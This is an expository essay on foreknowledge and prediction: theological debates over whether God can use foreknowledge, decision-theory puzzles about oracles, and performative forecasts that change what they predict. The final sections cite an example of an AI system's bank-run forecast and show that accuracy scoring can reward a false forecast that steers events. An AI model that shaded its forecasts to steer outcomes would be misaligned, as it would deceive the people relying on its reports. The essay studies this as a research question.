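| Satan declares rock | God silently chooses paper | No | No |
| Adam responds to temptation | Choosing Eve's fruit | No | Perhaps very slightly |
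| The Allies are encircled | Preparing calm seas and fog | Possibly | Yes |
| The Allies are encircled | Spoiling the sausages | Almost certainly not | Perhaps very slightly |

Hunt thinks an influence creates a circle only if it affects whether the event happens, while Hasker thinks an influence on the details is enough, because God learns of the encirclement by seeing the event itself. Hunt seems to have the better case. If the sausages had stayed fresh, God would have seen a very slightly different event but would still have learnt that the Allies were encircled, which is the fact God acted on.

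Even Hasker's stricter test doesn't obviously rule out the rock-paper-scissors game. God's choice is purely mental, so it releases no heat and moves no air until Satan has declared. The test would more easily rule out a game played by a human with an oracle, because human thinking is a physical process.

### Peeking between the fingers

Hasker considers another objection the most important because it doesn't need the principle about origins. He compares the God Hunt and Zimmerman describe to a child playing hide-and-seek who peeks between her fingers. God looks at one part of the future and ignores the rest, but the rest can still be known. It is therefore already settled, and it includes the decisions God is supposed to be making. Hasker concludes that "God has no open options".

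Hasker claims more than the fatalist does, though his argument resembles the fatalist's step from "it will happen" to "it is inevitable". He says the decision is settled before God makes it, in the order of explanation as well as in time. If that were so, God would have nothing left to decide.

A defender of simple foreknowledge seems to have little reason to accept this. On that view, God foresees an event because it will happen. God's choosing paper therefore settles the fact that God will choose paper, so that fact can't come before the choice in the order of explanation. To put the fact first, Hasker has to treat the future as settled all at once, instead of each part being settled by whatever brings it about.

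The objection also seems to conflict with Hasker's concession, for the sake of argument, that complete foreknowledge leaves people free. If a settled future left God no options, it would leave Adam none either. Hasker could answer that only God is trying to use foreknowledge, but his argument depends on the future's being settled, not on anyone's using their knowledge of it. He seems to have reopened the question of whether foreknowledge rules out freedom, which the debate had set aside.

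### Deciding whether to begin

If Hunt's and Zimmerman's replies succeed, some of God's decisions can still get no help from foreknowledge. Zimmerman describes God's knowledge as having many stages, which follow the order of explanation:

1. God knows only necessary truths, and decides how the world should begin.
2. God then knows which free choices people will make first, and decides what the world should be like until the next ones.
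3. God then knows those choices too, and so on.

The decision to create free people comes before any knowledge of what they will do. Zimmerman therefore argued that simple foreknowledge makes creation "risky", since it would be circular for God to base the decision to create on its outcome.

Smith (2012), in *On Zimmerman's 'The Providential Usefulness of "Simple Foreknowledge"'*, questions whether acting on foreknowledge involves circular explanation. Suppose God makes the world partly because Adam will freely tend the garden. God's knowledge explains his act of creating the world by giving a reason for it, and that act explains Adam's gardening by causing it. Smith argues that if these are different kinds of explanation, we can't combine them to conclude that God's act explains itself. He adds that knowing Adam *will* tend the garden differs from knowing, later, that he *is* tending it.

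This may show that the act doesn't explain itself, but it doesn't obviously satisfy Hunt's principle, which concerns dependence of any kind. If God had not made the world, Adam would not have tended the garden and God would not have foreseen that he would, so God's position is much like Osmo's.

Smith also argues that simple foreknowledge would be worth having even if creation were risky. With it, God could have a complete plan for history, including a response to everything people will actually do, before carrying out any part of it. The God of open theism could not plan this fully and could be surprised.

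Grössl (2025), in *Providence as "Responsible Risk-Taking"*, thinks the God of open theism could do just as well by preparing a response to every choice people might make. This seems right if God follows Zimmerman's stages strictly, since each of God's decisions then depends only on choices people made before God acts. It is wrong about rock-paper-scissors, because a player who has to choose first can't use a plan like "paper if he declares rock". God has an advantage in the game and the Eden case only because God looks ahead out of sequence.

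### Knowing what people would do

A God who also knew what people would do in every possible situation wouldn't have to look ahead at all. The sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina held that God has this knowledge, and his followers are called Molinists. They call it middle knowledge because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths and God's knowledge of what will actually happen:

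1. God knows what must be true and what could be true.
2. God knows what each person would freely do in each situation.
3. God decides which situations to bring about.
4. God therefore knows everything that will happen.

Suppose that Adam would yield to a fig and refuse an apple, while Eve would do the reverse. If God knows this before deciding anything, God can offer Adam an apple and Eve a fig, and both will resist. God's choice depends on what each would do if offered either fruit, which doesn't depend on which fruit they actually get, so there is no circle. Such a God could also know what would follow from making the world before deciding to make it. Hunt notes that a God with this kind of knowledge, called middle knowledge, would have no use for foreknowledge, since middle knowledge is a better guide to action.

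This view requires truths about what free people would do in situations they never face. Suppose nobody ever offers Adam a pear. If his choice would have been free, nothing about his character or circumstances settles whether he would have taken it, and he never makes the choice that could have settled it, so it is unclear what could make it true that he would have taken it. Philosophers call this the grounding objection, and Grössl thinks it is fatal to the view. Pruss illustrates a similar doubt by supposing that the moon were made of French cheese. It is neither true that the moon would then be Brie nor true that it wouldn't be.

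In *Hasker on Divine Knowledge*, Craig defends middle knowledge by arguing that truths about what people would freely choose are grounded in states of affairs that belong to the actual world logically before that world is complete. A critic may ask how a choice that nobody makes could belong to the actual world.

Middle knowledge also constrains God, who can't choose what people would freely do. *Molinism and divine prophecy of free actions* points out that God might have preferred these truths to be different. If Adam would yield to every fruit in the garden, God can't get him to resist freely by changing the fruit.

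Prophecy remains awkward even for a Molinist. Because God never lies, Peter would do whatever God told him he would do, whether that was denying Jesus or not denying him. This is trivially true, so it doesn't help God decide what to say. The Molinist Thomas Flint proposed that God instead considers what Peter would do in the same circumstances without the prophecy. Pruss thinks this can work only with relevant similarity principles, though weaker ones than he needs without middle knowledge. He is also persuaded, in most cases, by the objection that decisions based on middle knowledge are themselves circular.

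### What a limited predictor can use

A predictor that infers the future from present evidence can't create a circle like Osmo's, because its forecasts don't depend on the future events themselves. But as Hunt observes, such a forecast holds only "so long as I do nothing to interfere", and a predictor that overlooks this condition can choose badly.

In the earlier case, nobody can leave the river town and closing the gate costs 600 units. The forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of heavy rain in the hills, which will flood the town unless she closes the gate. But she puts the chance of a flood at only 1 per cent, because she nearly always closes the gate in such weather.

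The forecast of rain can guide her, because the gate has no effect on the rain. Leaving the gate open has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units, so closing it saves 300. The forecast about the town can't guide her in the same way. If she took 1 per cent as the chance of a flood with the gate open, she would expect to lose only 10 units and would wrongly leave it open.

To find out whether she can safely use a forecast, a predictor should ask whether the event would turn out the same whichever act she chose. Answering this takes some knowledge of what her acts would affect, but much less than middle knowledge, which covers what everyone would do in every situation. She only needs to know that none of the acts open to her would change that particular event.

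She doesn't need Hasker's guarantee either. If moving the gate could change the chance of heavy rain by one in a billion, ignoring that effect would add at most about a millionth of a unit to her expected loss. For a predictor that is sometimes wrong anyway, such a tiny influence is another small source of error.

Forecasts about people need more care, because people may notice what the forecaster does and react to it. Hunt imagines someone who foresees that the authorities will issue a warrant for his arrest on Monday, and so leaves the country today. If he buys a plane ticket and withdraws his savings, the authorities may become suspicious and arrest him sooner.

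## Choosing after being told the outcome

Suppose an oracle tells the flood forecaster that the town will stay dry, and she is sure the report is right. Closing the gate may be what keeps the town dry. Does she still have a reason to pay for closing it?

David Lewis thought that choosing after being told the outcome was more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. He wrote in 1981 that he had "no firm views" about such cases, and in a 1982 letter that it seemed "completely unclear" how a rational agent would act in them. Price quotes both remarks in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) and argues that such cases should change how we think about causes. Gallow argues that foreknowledge exposes an old problem for causal decision theory rather than creating a new one.

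### What an act would bring about

Gallow writes the value of an act A as

V(A) = C · would_A · D

Call each complete way things might be a world. C lists the agent's credence in each world, and D lists how desirable each world is. The middle term, would_A, gives the probabilities of what would happen in each world if the agent did A. Multiplying the three together amounts to this:

1. Take a world that might be the actual one.
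2. Work out what would probably happen if the agent did A in that world, and average how desirable those results are.
3. Do the same for every other world, then average the answers, weighting each by the agent's credence in that world.

An evidential decision theorist doesn't use would_A, and averages D using the agent's credences given that she does A. Causal decision theorists need would_A but disagree about how to define it. Their disagreement rarely matters unless an oracle has told the agent the outcome.

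In the case Gallow calls Foreknown Loss, someone is about to flip a fair coin. For $50 you can buy a bet that pays $150 if the coin lands heads, so you would gain $100 on heads and lose $50 on tails. Going by the chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25. Then an oracle tells you that the coin will land tails, so you should now refuse the bet.

A causal theorist who always uses the chances for would_A gets this wrong. For her, betting is worth $25 in every world, including those where the coin lands tails, so no report about the coin could lower the bet's value. The philosopher Jack Spencer blames the assumption that the chance of heads is still 50 per cent. On his view, if you know that the coin will land tails, the chance of heads is zero, so nobody could foresee the result of a toss that was still fair.

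Gallow keeps the coin fair and changes would_A instead. He starts from an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" now seems certain, even though the chance of heads was only 50 per cent. Betting would not have influenced the coin, so when we imagine you betting, we leave the coin's result as it was. Gallow adopts two rules:

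- Causal independence: if your choice has no causal influence on a fact, that fact would be the same whatever you chose.
- Strong centering: if you are in fact going to do A, then what would happen if you did A is what will actually happen.

By the first rule, the coin would land tails even if you bet, so the bet is worth −$50 and you should refuse it. Kment defends a similar idea in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. He judges an act by how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent does it and every fact her decision doesn't affect stays as it is.

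The second rule would not be enough by itself. Let *q* be your credence that you will bet. If you are going to bet, betting loses $50. If you aren't, the second rule doesn't apply, and betting is still worth $25 when calculated from the chances. The bet's value is then −50*q* + 25(1 − *q*) = 25 − 75*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 1/3. Someone who was almost sure they would refuse would then have a reason to bet on heads while knowing that the coin would land tails.

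### Choosing which coin to flip

The oracle's report is harder to use if your choice can affect the event it describes. In Choosing the Chances, you have to flip either a black coin or a white coin. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and the white coin lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white one, you neither win nor lose. The oracle tells you that the coin you flip will land tails.

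It is tempting to think that you should obviously flip the white coin, since tails is coming anyway. But the oracle has foreseen only one toss:

- If you are going to flip the black coin, the oracle foresaw the black coin landing tails, so flipping it will lose you $90.
- If you are going to flip the white coin, the oracle foresaw the white coin landing tails, and you have learnt nothing about how the black coin would have landed. Flipping it would have been worth 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 90 = $30.

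If *q* is your credence that you will flip the black coin, flipping it is therefore worth −90*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 − 120*q*. This is negative if *q* is above 1/4, so you should flip the black coin unless you are more than 25 per cent confident that you will flip it, in which case you should flip the white one.

Suppose that before the oracle spoke, you thought you were equally likely to flip either coin. Tails is twice as likely with the white coin, so the report lowers your credence in flipping the black one to 1/3. The black coin is then worth −$10 and you start to favour the white one. As you do, *q* falls below 1/4 and the black coin begins to look better.

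An evidential theorist does not have this problem, because given the report, flipping the black coin is a sure sign of losing $90. She flips the white coin and stays with her decision.

### "I shall survive"

A pauper has to fight in a battle tomorrow. He has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it, but buying armour would take his life savings. In Gallow's version of this case, the Pauper's Problem, he values his life ten times as much as his savings:

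| | Survives | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buys armour | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps savings | 11 | 1 |

Without an oracle, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and keeping his savings is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so he should buy. If an oracle tells him that he will survive, an evidential theorist would keep the savings, because surviving with them is better news than surviving without them.

The oracle's prediction that the pauper will survive does not show that he can do without armour. He will fight the battle only once, so the prediction covers only the choice he actually makes. To conclude that he will survive whatever he does, he would have to know that he would survive both with armour and without it. If he is going to wear armour, the oracle foresaw him surviving in it, and he would still have had a 90 per cent chance of dying without it. If he is going to fight without armour, he will be lucky, and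 buying it would have wasted his savings.

Let *q* be his credence that he will buy the armour:

- Buying is worth 10 if he is going to buy, and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if he isn't. Its value is 10*q* + 9(1 − *q*) = 9 + *q*.
- Keeping his savings is worth 2 if he is going to buy, and 11 if he isn't. Its value is 2*q* + 11(1 − *q*) = 11 − 9*q*.

The two are equal when *q* is 1/5, so by Gallow's formula he should buy only if he is more than 1/5 confident that he will. He probably will be that confident after hearing good news about the battle, because the news is also evidence that he will wear armour. If his credence that he would buy was 1/2 before the news, it rises to 0.9. It would end up below 1/5 only if it had started below 1/37.

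The forecaster can answer her own question in the same way. Suppose again that nobody can leave the town, closing the gate costs 600 units, and there is a 90 per cent chance of rain, which will flood the town if the gate is open. The oracle says the town will stay dry. If she is going to leave the gate open, there will be no rain and she will lose nothing. If she is going to close it, leaving it open would have had an expected loss of 900 units. She should therefore close it if she is more than 2/3 confident that she will.

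*Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* discusses a baseball bet that shows how much the pauper's mistake could lose you. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 unit or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. An oracle tells you that you will win your bet. It would be a mistake to back the Red Sox in order to win 2 units instead of 1, because that bet would win only on a day when the Red Sox were going to win anyway. If you had thought yourself equally likely to back either team, the Yankees still have a 90 per cent chance of winning after the oracle's report. By Gallow's formula, backing them is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 units, and backing the Red Sox is worth −0.7.

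Philosophers disagree about what Lewis's own theory implies for the pauper. His formula uses the probability of each outcome given an act and the facts about what depends on what. Price points out that in such cases we could take this probability either from the chances or from everything the agent has learnt. The pauper should buy, by 9 to 2, if we use the chances, but should keep his savings, by 11 to 10, if we include the oracle's report. Gallow reads Lewis in the first way, and Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, reads him in the second.

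The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2016 that the Pauper's Problem is no threat to causal decision theory, because the theory's supporters can specify would_A to get whichever verdict they prefer. Gallow thinks they have less freedom. The versions of the theory on which the pauper should definitely buy, or definitely not buy, each break one of his two rules, and so give bad advice in Foreknown Loss or in Choosing the Chances.

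### Advice that changes with your expectations

It is odd to tell the pauper to buy armour only if he expects to buy it, and Gallow accepts that this is a defect in causal decision theory. He thinks that being about to do an act shouldn't change whether it is permissible. In other work, he has explored ways to revise the theory.

Gallow denies that foreknowledge is to blame, because the same thing happens without an oracle. In Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper, you must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city he predicted you would choose. If avoiding Death is worth 1 and meeting him is worth 0, the value of going to Aleppo equals your credence that you will go to Damascus, and vice versa. So you should go to the city you don't expect to visit. Gallow adds a version in which a fairy godmother has left a cake in the city she predicted, so you should go to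 the city you do expect to visit. Choosing the Chances resembles Death in Damascus, and the Pauper's Problem resembles the fairy godmother case.

Gallow also thinks the comparisons behind this advice are correct. If you are on the road to Aleppo, going to Damascus would save your life. If the pauper has bought armour, the armour probably saved his life. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses causal decision theory's dependence on self-prediction to defend the theory against a dilemma that Adam Elga posed for agents in a deterministic world.

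This still leaves the pauper without a firm answer. He might get one by asking which rule he would have adopted before the oracle spoke. A rule of buying armour whatever he hears gives him a 90 per cent chance of surviving and is worth 9, while a rule of never buying it gives him only a 10 per cent chance of hearing good news and is worth 2. This favours buying, at least for those who think that a good plan can bind an agent later. Hunt's principle about circles supports a similar conclusion. The oracle's report depends on whether the pauper survives, which depends on whether he buys armour, so he can't base that decision on the report and would have to decide as if he hadn't heard it.

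### A sticker on a Christmas present

The pauper has an influence that is easy to overlook. Gallow uses another case, Sticker, to show how people can also imagine an influence they don't have. Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on one of the presents, which won't change who opens which. The oracle tells you that the present you'll put the sticker on contains the toy. Should you put it on your own?

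Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, uses causal graphs to study choices involving crystal balls and time travellers. According to Gallow, Hitchcock's theory requires you to put the sticker on your own present if you want the toy. The theory changes the order of two steps. Let C₀ be your credences before you have any evidence, and let E be your evidence, including the oracle's report:

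- Causal decision theory: V(A) = (C₀ | E) · would_A · D. You take account of the evidence first, and then suppose that you do A.
- Hitchcock: H(A) = ((C₀ · would_A) | E) · D. You suppose that you do A first, and then take account of the evidence.

The order matters in Sticker because you have evidence about the effects of your choice. Without such evidence, it wouldn't matter. Before the oracle speaks, there are four equally likely possibilities, since the toy may be in either present and the sticker may go on either. If you take account of the report first, two remain: the toy and sticker are both on your side, or both on your sister's. Moving the sticker wouldn't move the toy, so your chance of having the toy is 1/2 wherever you put the sticker. On Hitchcock's order, you first suppose that the sticker is on your present, which leaves an even chance that the toy is there. You then apply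 the report, which rules out the toy being in your sister's present. If the toy is worth 1 and the coal 0, putting the sticker on your own present is therefore worth 1, and putting it on your sister's is worth 0.

An evidential theorist agrees with Hitchcock here. Gallow thinks both are under an illusion of control. Where you put the sticker determines what you should believe about the toy, but Santa packed the toy before you chose. To dispel the illusion, Gallow suggests watching someone else choose when you know more than they do. Suppose your sister values the toy at $100 and can pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present. If you have looked inside her present and seen the toy, you know it would be hers without the sticker. If you have seen coal, you know the sticker won't help. Either way, she would be wasting $90.

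The pauper and the person flipping coins are open to the opposite mistake, a fatalistic illusion. The pauper will be certain of surviving whether he expects to buy armour or not, so it seems as if buying it can make no difference. The table separates what a choice affects in each case, taking the oracle's report as certain:

| Case | Event | Does your choice affect your credence in it? | Does your choice affect the event? |
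|---|---|---|---|
| Foreknown Loss | The coin lands tails | No | No |
| Choosing the Chances | The coin you flip lands tails | No | Yes |
| Pauper's Problem | You survive | No | Yes |
| Sticker | You have the toy | Yes | No |

Gallow's point about fatalism seems to me stronger than his argument about the sticker, since even an evidential theorist can accept that the armour may be what saves the pauper. The sticker argument will mainly persuade people who already take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box can answer that sisters who pay for the sticker always get the toy.

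### Redrawing the causes

Price avoids the dispute over cases like Sticker by changing what "cause" means. He first argues that Lewis can't consistently handle inside information about chances. In Price's example, you can bet for free on a fair coin, winning $100 if you correctly bet heads and $50 if you correctly bet tails. Based on the chances alone, betting heads is worth $50 and betting tails $25. But a reliable informant tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the time. With this information, betting heads is worth $1 and betting tails $49.50.

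Lewis thought that inside information of this kind should override the chances, which favours betting on tails. Price then adds the option of not betting. The informant's figure now applies only if you bet, and Lewis's decision theory excludes evidence that depends on your own act. Lewis would have to give up one of these views or recommend tails when you must bet and heads when you can decline. Recommending both seems absurd, because nobody has a reason to decline a free bet.

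Price defines causation by its role in decisions. Roughly, event B depends causally on event A if an expert deciding whether to bring about A would treat A as changing the probability of B. On this definition, your choice in Newcomb's problem affects what is in the opaque box, and both decision theories favour taking only that box. According to Gallow, Price also accepts that the sticker would cause Santa to have given you the toy. Price adds that people could keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but should then follow the evidence when it conflicts with causation in that sense.

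Anyone who thinks that causation doesn't depend on what agents know will find this hard to accept. Gallow's rules also offer a less drastic answer to Price's puzzle. If *q* is your credence that you will bet, your credence in heads is 0.01*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), and it stays the same whatever you choose because the bet doesn't influence the coin. Betting on tails is better than betting on heads if *q* is above about 0.34. Since you can't lose by betting, you should expect to bet, and so you should bet on tails.

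### Smoking after a bad test result

Stern has a different reason for revising Hitchcock's theory. In an example he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random and break down its door. Your crystal ball shows that your door will be broken tomorrow. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot. If you don't, the burglar almost certainly will. If you do, the broken door is no longer evidence of a burglary, and the probability of a burglary returns to 1 in 1,000.

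On Hitchcock's theory, you should kick down the door if you hate burglary enough. Stern answers that a causal theorist shouldn't, because the kick has no effect on which house the burglar chooses, though he takes no side on whether the causal theorist is right. To get this result, he treats the foreseen event as if something independent of both you and its usual causes had brought it about. If F is what you have foreseen and E is now only your ordinary evidence, Gallow writes the theory as

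S(A) = (C₀ | E) · would_AF · D

You ask what would happen if you did A and F still happened. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not you kick, so you don't kick, because kicking would hurt your foot. You reach the same decision using Gallow's formula.

Gallow and Stern disagree about whether you should smoke in a case Gallow calls Future Medical Test. In this case, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. You would enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer. An oracle tells you that a future test will find your lungs blackened. Stern thinks you should smoke, because your lungs will blacken whatever you do, so you may as well enjoy the cigarettes.

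Stern defends this with an idea he finds in Frank Ramsey. While deciding, an agent should treat her choice as irrelevant to anything she already regards as settled. Usually only the past is settled, but an oracle can settle part of the future too. So while you decide whether to smoke, you set aside the possibility that smoking will be what blackens your lungs. Stern doesn't claim you should really believe they will blacken for some other reason, since you may be about to blacken them by smoking.

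Gallow replies that Stern has made the fatalist's mistake. You know that your lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever you do. He then stipulates that, in the example, almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. If a friend hears the oracle, smokes and dies of cancer, smoking killed her, and she would have lived if she had abstained.

Abstaining would also give you a reason to doubt the report. Suppose the oracle makes a mistake once in 1,000 times, and only one non-smoker in a million develops blackened lungs. If you abstain, the oracle is about 1,000 times as likely to be wrong as right, so an evidential theorist who dreads cancer would abstain too. If other causes blackened the lungs of one non-smoker in ten, the oracle would probably be right even about an abstainer, and an evidential theorist would usually smoke. Causal theory's advice to you would then depend again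 on what you expected to do. If you were going to smoke, smoking would probably be what harmed you, but if you were going to abstain, your lungs would probably blacken anyway and smoking would have been harmless.

Hitchcock and Stern both treat a choice as an intervention from outside the usual course of causes. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* objects that an agent can face a real decision even if earlier causes fully determine what she does. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern acknowledges that treating choices as interventions doesn't guarantee the verdicts causal theorists want once an agent has evidence about the effects of her choice.

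### When the oracle foresees a foolish choice

In Gallow's last and simpler case, you can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. You should still take the $100, because the oracle's report hasn't changed what you want or what either choice would get you. You have only learned that you are going to choose badly, much as Gallow might know that he will sleep through his meeting.

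Suppose you take the $1 and excuse yourself by saying that you knew you would. Gallow answers that you could have started to deliberate and seriously considered taking the $100. As you formed an intention to take it and saw yourself carrying it out, you would have become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you had misremembered, and you would no longer have known that you were going to take the $1. An agent shouldn't base a choice on knowledge she would lose if she thought properly about what to do.

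The same pair of options is also a problem for Stern's theory. Suppose the oracle says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold this fixed while imagining that you take the $1, you will imagine ending up $100 richer anyway, so taking the $1 seems just as good. Stern wasn't concerned with reports that reveal what the agent will choose. His method works well for the broken door, which the burglar might break without your help, but here only your own choice would make you $100 richer.

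## Predictions that change what they predict

A person who hears a prediction that she will take $1 may take $100 because of it. Many forecasts about people can change what those people do. A forecast of a petrol shortage can cause one by sending drivers to the pumps. Drivers may also stay at home when they hear a forecast of heavy traffic, which keeps the road clear. Publishing a forecast is therefore an intervention if people react to it, and a predictor has to allow for that reaction to publish accurate forecasts.

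### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it was about (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Two papers answered him in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on elections and one by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may.

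Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let *f*(*p*) be the event's probability once people have heard her. Her announcement is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*.

For example, the bridge out of the river town may jam at the start of a holiday. If drivers expect a clear road, the probability of a jam is 0.9. The more likely they think a jam is, the more of them stay at home, so announcing a forecast of *p* makes the probability *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*. If a forecaster announces her private forecast of 0.9, the probability falls to 0.18. If she announces 0.5, the probability is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which matches her announcement.

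The 1954 papers showed that an accurate announcement exists whenever *f* is continuous, which means that a small change in the announcement never makes the probability jump. The argument has three steps:

1. Draw the graph of *f* for announcements from 0 to 1, and draw the diagonal line on which the true probability equals the announced one.
2. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it.
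3. A graph without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and an announcement at that point is accurate.

The proof for forecasts of several quantities at once uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Simon applied the argument to polls whose publication wins votes for the leading candidate or the underdog. Vote shares move in small jumps because votes are whole numbers, but some forecast will still be wrong by no more than the largest jump.

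A forecaster can know that an accurate announcement exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know how people form their expectations, including how much they believe her. If half the drivers at the bridge ignored her, *f*(*p*) would be 0.9 − 0.4*p* and the accurate announcement would be about 0.64. If she announced 0.5, the probability of a jam would be 0.7.

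Palacio-Vera's own model gives more hope for correct public traffic forecasts. He uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" for people who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors joining a bank run are trackers. People in his model revise expectations that turn out to be wrong. If enough of them are hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her fully, she may be able to make a correct public prediction even when she can't make a correct private one, because her announcement causes what it predicts.

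Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### The person who does the opposite

The essay *Decision Theory is multifaceted* describes a hypothetical person choosing between two options. A perfect predictor writes down which option the person will choose and hands him the note. He reads it and chooses the other one.

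Giving him a probability instead doesn't help. If he chooses M whenever the announced probability of M is below 0.5, and N otherwise, then *f* jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and never equals the announced probability. The 1954 argument doesn't apply because *f* isn't continuous.

A comment on the essay replies that a predictor can only predict what he will do given what it writes. It may know that he will choose N if it writes M, M if it writes N, and M if it writes nothing. All of these predictions can be correct, even though any choice it announces to him will be wrong. It could keep its forecast in a sealed envelope until he had chosen. It could also easily control him, by writing M if it wanted him to choose N.

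*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that random announcements can pass many tests of accuracy even if people react abruptly. Suppose our contrarian faces the same choice between M and N every day, and a forecaster tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to announce a 0.49 or 0.51 probability that he will choose M. He chooses M after hearing 0.49 and N after hearing 0.51. Her average announcement is 0.5, and he chooses M half the time, so her forecasts would pass a test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 alike.

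Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such announcements efficiently from data, however people react, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits. He also warns that these forecasts may be nearly useless. The contrarian's choices depend entirely on the announcement, but someone who took the forecasts at face value would learn no more from them than from a coin toss.

### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

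A forecast can also have several accurate versions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example,

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

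This equals *p* at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table adds the expected squared error, the penalty used earlier to measure accuracy:

| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Announcing a probability of 0.1 reassures depositors and announcing 0.9 alarms them, and either forecast turns out to be accurate. Both have the same expected error, so a forecaster who is committed to honesty and otherwise cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one. She needs another aim to choose between them, such as protecting the depositors. If she announces 0.1 to protect them, she is intervening without saying anything false.

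When God's gift to Adam depended on foreseeing Eve's response, and his gift to Eve on foreseeing Adam's, two histories could fit the same rules, with nothing to explain which one happened. In the bank case, the forecaster's announcement explains which outcome happened. She may still be responsible if she keeps quiet, because depositors will then act on what they already expect, and she may know what that is.

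### Correcting the forecast again and again

A forecaster who doesn't know *f* could keep correcting her forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this strategy in machine learning, where engineers routinely retrain a model on new data when its forecasts become inaccurate. The paper calls predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they predict.

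Suppose that in the first year the forecaster announces a 0.9 probability of a jam at the bridge. Over many bridges like this one, she finds that jams happen 18 per cent of the time, so the next year she announces 0.18. The true probability then rises to 0.756, and when she announces that, it falls to about 0.295. Each error is in the opposite direction from the last and 80 per cent as large, so her announcements gradually approach 0.5.

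This works because a change in the announcement changes the true probability by a smaller amount. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, she would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, even though 0.5 would be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many adjustable numbers. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and β how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error and a single announced probability, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1.

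A stable model is the best model for the data it helps produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because nothing its users observe gives them a reason to change it, although another model might do better once people had reacted to it. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts with any forecast above 0.6 and keeps correcting it will end up at 0.9, and one that starts below 0.6 will end up at 0.1. Whoever picks the first forecast may therefore decide what happens to the bank without realising it.

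*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that many other learning methods also converge to stability. The result covers any method that updates after each new observation and, in the long run, does almost as well on average as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

### When accuracy rewards a false forecast

Organisations often reward forecasters for accuracy. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and squared error gives one such rule. But the usual proofs assume that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later work has left it unstated.

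The assumption matters. Take an event for which *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*:

| Announcement | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The only honest announcement is 0.5, but it has the largest expected error. If the forecaster announces 1, she overstates the event's probability by 0.2, but she also makes the event predictable enough that her expected error is lower than if she had announced 0.5.

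Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". If a forecaster switched from an honest forecast of 0.5 to 1 and the world stayed the same, her expected error would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But announcing the new forecast raises the event's probability to 0.8, which lowers her expected error from 0.5 to 0.2. Steering has improved her score even though her new forecast fits the original world worse.

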